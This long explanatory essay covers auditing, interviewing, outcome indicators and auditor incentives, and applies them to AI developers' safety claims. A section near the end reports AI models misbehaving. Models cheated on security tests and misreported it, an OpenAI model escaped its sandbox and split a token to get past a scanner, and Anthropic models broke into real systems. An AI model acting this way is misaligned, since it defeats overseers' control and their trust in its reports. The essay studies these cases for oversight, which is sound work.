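A good interviewer asks about specific events, because staff can recite procedures from the manual. For example, an auditor might ask when a delivery note was last missing and what happened next. This is harder to bluff about, because a truthful answer usually includes a date, a colleague's name or an email. The auditor still has to check these details, since inquiry alone is not enough.

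An auditor should put the same question to people at several levels. Suppose the finance director says that nobody overrules the manager, the manager says it happens occasionally, and the manager's assistant says it happens at the end of every quarter. The director may be answering honestly without knowing what his deputies do. The auditor now knows to examine the payments from the last week of each quarter.

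The auditor should choose the interviewees herself from the payroll, including people who work nights and people who have recently changed jobs. She should also interview more people than she needs, to protect her sources. If she speaks to only one assistant and then asks to see the quarter-end payments, the director will know who told her about them.

Candour can matter more than the number of interviews. Suppose six of the 60 people in a finance department saw the director overrule the manager, and an auditor interviews ten people at random. She has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the six. But if each witness has only a one in four chance of speaking up, her chance of hearing about it falls to 23 per cent. Interviewing 20 people would raise that to 41 per cent. If she still interviewed ten but made witnesses feel safe enough that three in four would speak up, her chance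 would be 56 per cent.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets US workplace-safety inspectors "question privately" any employer or employee during an inspection. An ordinary worker may ask for a representative to be present, but the employer can't insist on sitting in. Company lawyers usually attend interviews with managers, whose statements can count against the company. A worker may refuse to talk, but OSHA can then issue a subpoena. The act also forbids retaliation, though a worker who suffers it has only 30 days to complain to OSHA.

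A financial auditor has no such power. If the company won't let her speak to someone, she can refuse to give a clean opinion, which is a serious threat to a listed company. An outside evaluator at an AI company usually has only the access the company agreed to.

### Coached workers

Auditors who check conditions in clothing factories rely heavily on interviews, and factory managers have learned to prepare for them. *Looking for a Quick Fix* (2005), by the labour-rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, draws on interviews with 670 workers at 40 factories in eight countries. Workers said managers told them what to say to auditors and warned that the factory would lose orders if they complained. Auditors often interviewed workers inside the factory, where supervisors could see whom they had called.

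Workers interviewed away from the factory can speak without a supervisor watching. After interviewing workers off site, the Worker Rights Consortium, which investigates factories, reported in 2019 that managers and supervisors at three jeans factories in Lesotho had coerced women into sex. The monitoring programmes of the clothing brands that bought from the factories had not exposed the abuse. This suggests that off-site interviews find more, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the investigators also spent longer on the subject and knew what they were looking for.

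Workers can have reasons to withhold information even in private interviews. A worker who expects a bad audit to close the factory may lie to protect her job, even when interviewed at home.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Laura Boudreau and colleagues ran a phone survey experiment with workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer to measure how much fear reduces reports of harassment. When they asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8 per cent sexual harassment. They told other workers that the survey would automatically record a random share of answers as "yes", so nobody could tell from a recorded "yes" what a particular worker had said. Among these workers, the estimated rates were about 6 and 7 per cent. Building rapport with workers before asking made no difference.

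The researchers can remove the false answers from the total because they know how many to expect. Suppose the survey records a random fifth of the answers as "yes" regardless of what workers say, and 6 per cent of workers have suffered harassment. The recorded rate will be about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or 24.8 per cent. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 gives 6 per cent. An auditor can use this method to estimate how common a problem is, but she can't follow up an individual answer.

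### Who exposes fraud

Employees sometimes come forward before anyone interviews them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, while the companies' auditors exposed 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the securities laws, exposed 7 per cent.

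In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The prospect of money seems to have encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

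These shares cover only exposed frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. Employees expose more frauds than auditors do, but most frauds seem to escape both groups.

Under a 2010 law, the SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It rejected all 24 claims it decided in the next three months, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Whistleblower Network News reports that by August 2026, awards for the fiscal year had reached more than $88 million, shared among 25 people.

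The programme also attracts many unhelpful submissions. The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. It permanently barred five people that year for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards. It also denied awards to 275 people, but their tips weren't necessarily false. Some may have reported something true that the SEC already knew, or spoken only after investigators contacted them. Dividing awards by tips would also be a misleading measure of the tips' quality, because cases take years and those with smaller penalties don't qualify for awards.

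Companies' own hotlines give a better idea of how many reports are sound. NAVEX, which runs such hotlines, found that its clients confirmed about 45 per cent of the reports they investigated in 2023. The rest included mistaken or malicious reports and others that were impossible to prove. The companies were also judging complaints about themselves.

A hotline that receives no complaints is not a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined more than 900 American companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Staff at those companies may have trusted the hotline more. If a company has received no complaints, an auditor should find out whether staff know the hotline exists and what happened to the last person who used it.

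### One interview at Anthropic

An auditor could ask an AI developer's staff when a safety test last delayed a release, and who decided that the release could go ahead. She would put both questions to the engineer who ran the test, the head of the safety team and the executive who signed the approval, then compare their answers with the dated test results.

METR tried something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers first gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent.

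METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers in its internal Slack, and let METR privately contact them and other employees to arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. METR has since interviewed staff during a much longer stay at the company.

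The set-up followed good practice in several ways, but a single interview can't reveal much, particularly if the employee worked on only part of what the checklist covered. Volunteers may also be more comfortable with the company's position than colleagues who didn't volunteer. METR had separately asked Anthropic to let its staff read the completed checklist so they could object to anything untrue. This is a useful check, but it leaves fewer people who can give an independent account. Ideally, the interviewer would speak to staff before they read the checklist.

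A follow-up question to the company was more productive. Anthropic had initially told METR, perhaps sincerely, that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. This matters because a model that is penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

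METR also asked about whistleblowing. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of failures to follow its safety policy in relation to sabotage. An outsider can't tell whether that is reassuring without knowing how freely staff use the reporting channel.

### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions again in its February 2026 risk report. It had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but the model had become too good for most of the company's existing tests to answer this, so it surveyed 16 members of staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

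METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 people had put the probability at 45 per cent, which would be alarming, the result would have looked the same as if they had all put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people give any percentage.

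The wording may also have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. The survey's opening lines described it as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety framework. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who thought the model might have those capabilities had to contradict the label.

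Five people initially gave answers implying a higher risk. Anthropic messaged those five but not the other 11, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, questioning only the people who gave unwelcome answers can only lower the number of those answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that person as a "no".

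METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In a 2025 experiment, it had found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had slowed them down by 19 per cent. If staff all make the same error, interviewing more of them will not correct it.

In its May 2026 summary, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but thought Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to show this. METR based its own conclusion on its tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, although the company didn't redact anything.

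A developer could use the method from the Bangladeshi survey to ask its staff about misconduct, such as pressure to change a test result, but it would need far more than 16 respondents. If 6 per cent of staff had felt such pressure and the survey recorded a fifth of answers as "yes" regardless of what people said, 500 responses would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 16 responses, the margin would be about 26 points.

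### What AI staff risk by speaking

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, so speaking openly can cost employees money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Even without such an agreement, an employee who owns shares stands to lose money if a disclosure damages the company.

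Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she disputes the reasons it gave. Colleagues who can't tell which side is right may keep quiet anyway.

The main legal protections differ in whom they cover and what those people may report:

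| Law | Status in late 2026 | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks; other employees if they report a breach of the law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer retaliation | Breaches of the EU laws it lists |
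| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in the Senate | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of the law |

SB 53 forbids AI developers from using contracts to stop the employees it covers from reporting. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the text published by FindLaw. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with directors and officers every quarter. Directors and officers don't receive reports that accuse them.

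California's SB 53 leaves considerable gaps in whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it arises in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. An employee who expects 40 deaths and can't point to a broken law has no protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law also excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. It adds that the state can fine companies with revenue above $500 million at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue for damages.

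SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients, namely California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. Journalists and outside evaluators aren't included, so an employee who volunteers damaging information about the company to an evaluator such as METR can't rely on this part of the law. A developer that invites evaluators in could solve this by promising in writing not to punish employees for what they say in interviews, and by releasing them from their confidentiality agreements for that purpose.

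*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California is still working out how to implement SB 53. LawAI warned that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. The attorney general might therefore be unable to act on a protected warning.

The EU directive covers more people and lets them go straight to a regulator. They may also go public in some circumstances, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But the directive concerns breaches of law, so an employee who fears a lawful but dangerous experiment has a weaker claim to protection than one who can cite an article of the AI Act.

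The federal bill would fill part of that gap in the United States. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This standard has applied to federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues argue that someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned the government could not have been sure that existing law would protect them. Luskin notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill would only require whistleblowers to act in good faith.

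Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. By June 2026, it had not advanced in the Senate beyond referral to a committee, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also includes protections. Any of these measures that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress is also considering three broader bills on advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws.

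## Outcome indicators

An inspector can also measure the harm that a rule is meant to prevent, rather than what a firm's staff do. In the payments example, continuing losses to invented suppliers would show that the monthly review isn't working, however carefully the finance manager carries it out. Measuring harm also leaves the firm free to decide how to prevent it, so the regulator doesn't need to know as much about the work as the people who do it.

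Outcome figures are most reliable when the harm is common and the group is large, as in the study of California's randomised inspections. They are much weaker evidence about a single firm.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 per cent chance of a major explosion each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. A plant five times as dangerous would still have a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without an explosion.

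A clean record should therefore barely change an inspector's mind. Suppose she first thinks a plant is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of an explosion, or safe, with a 0.1 per cent risk. After ten years without an explosion, she should still think it has a 48 per cent chance of being dangerous. She would need about 300 clean years to rule out a yearly risk of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can learn from 25 clean payments.

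A regulator could watch 300 similar plants for one year. If none exploded, she could conclude that their average annual risk of explosion was probably below 1 per cent, but she wouldn't know which of them, if any, were dangerous.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a nearby stack, and the vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured another 180 people.

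The refinery's managers had been tracking its injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 people. Most such injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Training and protective equipment can prevent many of these, but preventing explosions depends on process safety, which means sound pipes, working alarms and good engineering.

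The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2007) found that the injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery had improved while leaks became more frequent. In July 2004 the refinery told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times material escaped from its equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year.

Even deaths hardly affected the figure, because BP counted a death the same as an injury. At a site with 2,000 workers, an explosion that killed 15 would add 0.75 to the yearly rate, the same as 15 cuts that needed stitches.

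BP had better evidence of the danger at its Texas City refinery than injury rates. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 of the refinery's employees, interviewed 112, and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. A business plan dated eight days before the March 2005 explosion warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". According to the US Chemical Safety Board, a BP vice-president said executives had considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved.

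The refinery also had plenty of ordinary paper compliance. Staff ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure without carrying them out, and marked an outdated version as current. Someone signed off the position of the trailers without properly analysing the danger. An inspector who watched a start-up or repeated the analysis could have discovered this, but the injury rate gave nobody a reason to do either.

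On the CSB's advice, BP appointed an outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, and noted that other companies did the same. BP's audits would not have corrected the mistake, because they mainly checked whether the legally required management systems existed and apparently did not assess whether those systems made the refineries safer.

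### Counting near misses

The Baker panel argued that past process accidents do little to predict future ones, since they are rare and often have unrelated causes. It recommended that BP also track signs that its protections were weakening. In 2010 the oil and chemical industries adopted a standard set of such indicators, as CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes. It has four tiers:

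| Tier | What it counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most serious escapes of hazardous material | National public reporting |
| 2 | Smaller escapes | National public reporting |
| 3 | Near misses, such as a safety valve having to open | Within each plant |
| 4 | Upkeep of the safety system, such as overdue repairs | Within each plant |

Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. Suppose one near miss in a hundred turns into an explosion. A plant with a 1 per cent yearly risk of explosion would have about one near miss a year, and a plant with a 5 per cent risk about five. After three years, an inspector would see roughly three near misses at the first plant and 15 at the second, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

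There had been many such warnings at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Staff did not report this, and managers did not check the computer records that showed it. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the stack system. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of its databases.

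Firms can satisfy some of the newer indicators on paper too, since a completed inspection is as easy to fake as any other form. Equipment can also fail after passing a real inspection. Counts that come straight from an instrument, such as how often a valve opened, are harder to falsify.

Near-miss reports are also ambiguous. If they double in a year, the plant may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report them. The Texas City business plan listed staff "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk.

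### Injuries missing from the log

American employers keep their own injury logs, and many are incomplete. *Occupational Safety & Health* (1988), a report by Congress's investigators at the GAO, cited two studies in which about 23 per cent of the workplaces visited had under-recorded injuries or illnesses, and a third in which about half of 40 chemical employers had incomplete logs. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* reports that, more recently, researchers in Washington State found that 90 per cent of employers had failed to record injuries correctly for the federal survey. All these figures are shares of employers, so a firm that made one mistake counts the same as one that hid most of its accidents.

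Researchers measure how many injuries are missing from employers' reports by matching the reports with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites such a comparison in six states. The federal survey of employers missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept workers off the job, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 injuries were in neither. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health* reports that, in California, compensation records capture about 75 per cent of such injuries and the federal survey is about as complete.

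Two incomplete lists of injuries are enough to estimate how many injuries appear in neither. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared a register of 70,063 injuries with one of 44,075. Of the injuries in the smaller register, 31,189, or 71 per cent, were also in the larger one. If the larger register captures 71 per cent of all injuries, the true total is 70,063 divided by 0.71, or about 99,000. The two registers together hold 82,949 different injuries, so about 16,000 are missing from both. After adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth, the researchers estimated that about 13,500 were missing. Under-reporting was 22.6 per cent among workers in insecure jobs and 15 per cent among those in standard jobs.

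The method assumes that being in one register doesn't make an injury more likely to be in the other. If employers who hide an injury from one register also tend to hide it from the other, the estimate will be too low. The method proved accurate in a Norwegian study of deaths at work, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, where estimates from two registers agreed with the number researchers found by searching four. The study also found strong signs that both government and insurance registers miss deaths, even though deaths are among the hardest outcomes to hide.

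### Bonuses and inspections

People have more reason to hide injuries when money depends on the figures. Suppose each member of a 20-person crew gets a $500 bonus for each month without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a cut hand costs the crew $10,000.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) examined why employers' injury figures are inaccurate, partly through a survey of occupational health practitioners. According to Workforce, 67 per cent of these practitioners had seen workers who feared dismissal or discipline for reporting an injury. More than half felt pressure from employers to play down injuries, and 47 per cent felt it from employees. Workers worried that colleagues would lose a bonus or a steak dinner if an injury was reported, while employers worried about insurance costs and losing contracts, according to an article published by the Massachusetts Nurses Association.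 The survey does not show how many injuries went unrecorded because of this pressure.

Removing a bonus can also cause problems. At Texas City, the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. The manager responsible said it had fallen since 2003, when the measure stopped counting towards bonuses. Either staff did less of the work once it no longer earned a bonus, or they had less reason to mark unfinished tasks as complete.

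Firms also have a reason to hide injuries if a regulator uses the figures to decide whom to inspect. Suppose the regulator inspects every firm that reports more than five injuries per 100 workers. A firm with seven can avoid inspection by recording only two-thirds of them, while an honest firm with five and a half gets inspected. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a Center for Progressive Reform paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers, found that selecting firms by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many that were fully compliant, and missed firms that under-reported and others whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone.

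OSHA carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at BP's Texas City refinery, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. After the 2005 explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million.

### Repairing the measure

A regulator can rely less on the firm by checking the figures itself. In October 2009 OSHA began sending inspectors to workplaces nationwide to review injury records, according to ISHN's *OSHA welcomes GAO's report on under-reporting of workplace injuries and illnesses*. It has since tightened the rules on severe injuries. Employers must report a death within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24, according to *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing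 factors*. These injuries are easier to verify than a sprained back because a hospital will usually have its own record.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends pairing each outcome measure with a check on the safeguard meant to achieve it. A plant might track the share of safety valves that staff test on time and the number that fail when needed. If staff report testing 98 per cent on time but valves keep failing, the tests are either badly designed or faked. An inspector can repeat a few tests to find out which.

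Regulators can also use outcome figures to choose whom to inspect, without basing penalties on them. OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to select the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Selecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries, which is easier to predict, would have worked nearly as well.

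This gain is calculated from past data, and OSHA would have to try the method to find out how much of it is real. Employers supply the injury figures, so the software may also rank a firm that hides accidents as safe. Some firms would also learn what attracts an inspector and adjust their reports. Keeping a share of inspections random would let OSHA check whether the firms ranked as safe really are.

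### AI incidents as evidence

The worst harms that AI developers' safety frameworks aim to prevent are rare or have never happened, so their absence is as uninformative as a clean decade at the chemical plant. Smaller failures can be more useful, though most have an innocent explanation that an investigator would need to rule out:

| Safeguard | Outcome that suggests it is hollow | Possible innocent explanation |
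|---|---|---|
| Filters on the public model | Ordinary users obtain prohibited answers | Someone has just discovered a new way around them |
| Isolation of models during tests | A model reaches an outsider's computer | The flaw was one that no reasonable check would have revealed |
| Monitoring of AI agents | An outsider notices an incident first | The outsider had information that the company lacked |
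| Testing before release | Serious misbehaviour appears within days | Customers use the model in ways nobody foresaw |

Many published misbehaviour rates measure how a model behaves, not whether its developer kept a promise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave five leading models a set of security tests, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Because the institute is independent of the developers, its results are better evidence than a company's own. But a cheating rate could be used to check a developer's commitment only if the developer had promised a maximum, as xAI did for lying.

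Measured rates of cheating also depend on how the tester defines and detects it. The AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's permitted scope or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. It uses an AI monitor to search the records, and treats its results as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases. When the institute asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated can't replace reading the record of what it did.

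A failure after testing can reveal a weakness in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company let some staff use under monitoring. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the software meant to confine it, then posted the results on a public website. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither kind of behaviour.

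These observations, which OpenAI made itself, are evidence that its tests had a design fault, not that its staff had skipped them. They are also relevant to a commitment, because OpenAI says it paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. An outsider could check that account against access logs. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, missing only cases it judged minor. It wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access several weeks earlier. By then, agents in one of its hacking tests had already attacked Hugging Face, so the absence of serious evasion in one setting did not predict behaviour in another.

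In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a problem much like under-reporting. OpenAI's models were mostly escaping to announce that they had finished their work, which made the escapes easy to notice. If others escaped for different reasons without announcing it, OpenAI might not know.

Anthropic's 2026 incidents are the closest thing to a test of how a company's safeguards operate. In July the company disclosed that several of its models had broken into real systems during security tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, and it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic later called the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models had kept to their assigned exercises and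 never hid what they had done.

The open internet connection is evidence about a control, unlike the break-ins, which are evidence about the models. Someone should have confirmed that the test environment was isolated before the tests began. To judge whether Anthropic broke a commitment, an auditor would need the wording of any promise about test isolation in force at the time and any record of who checked the connection. The auditor should also compare the date of each break-in with the date someone first noticed it, since a long gap would suggest that nobody was reading the test records.

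An auditor could estimate how many incidents a developer misses with the method from the Swedish injury study. Suppose the company's log lists 40 incidents from the past year, and a separate search of the same agents' records finds 30, of which 20 are also in the log. The log contains two-thirds of the incidents the search found, so its 40 incidents are probably about two-thirds of the true total. That total would be about 60, including ten that neither found. The auditor should then divide the total by the amount of work the agents did, because a company whose agents work ten times as many hours can have more incidents even if its safeguards are better. The log and the search must also use different methods to find incidents, because if both rely on the same AI monitor, they will tend to miss the same ones and the estimate will be too low.

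## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Every method described so far depends on an auditor who wants to find problems and report them. An auditor who doesn't can sample payments unlikely to reveal problems, warn the company before a surprise visit, or interview only the staff the company suggests. Even if her tests are almost certain to expose a control that exists only on paper, outsiders will rarely hear about it if she reports only one such finding in ten.

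An auditor can have a financial reason to file a false report. Suppose she makes $2,000 a year from a client that will keep her for another five years only if she reports what it wants. An honest report would cost her $10,000. If a false one has a 1 per cent chance of being detected and costing her a licence worth $200,000, it costs her only $2,000 on average. A regulator could make lying unprofitable by raising that chance above 5 per cent. It could also stop clients from choosing their auditors, so that she wouldn't lose work by being honest.

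### Audits sold below cost

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tried both remedies. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to submit an environmental audit every year. Under this system, each small or medium-sized plant hired and paid a private audit firm, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollution in the air and waste water, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

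Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules looked strict. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a token review. Under the rules, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports and close a plant that submitted no audit.

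Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some people said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably skipping measurements and making up the readings.

### The experiment

The researchers and the regulator tested a reformed system in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

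| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Backchecks | Auditors expected none | Independent staff rechecked a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

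A backcheck is a second, independent measurement that tests whether the auditor reported truthfully. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was, but not which plants would get one. If each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants had an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them would be checked.

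A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. The researchers therefore scored auditors on many readings. For each pollutant, they subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, which measures how much those readings vary. An auditor who reported 120 where the backcheck found 180 would score −0.6 if the standard deviation was 100. The researchers averaged the scores for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

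Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked a sample of plants audited under the ordinary system. They didn't warn the auditors, pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### False reports and real pollution

Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. The backcheck figure was 59 per cent. Seventy-three per cent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. If the plants had been keeping just within the limit, the backcheck readings would have bunched there too.

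Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of backcheck readings at these plants were within the limit, and the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. The reforms cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. They also removed nearly 70 per cent of the bias in the auditors' readings, which had averaged 0.30 standard deviations too low. Some false reporting continued under the reformed system, where 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

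The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

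The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits would probably have changed less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

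The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very high readings at plants under the ordinary system raise that group's average. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred the larger estimate because the plants with the very high readings had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

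The reforms didn't solve the problem of missing reports. About three in ten plants submitted no audit in each year, and the share didn't differ significantly between the two systems.

### The same auditors under both systems

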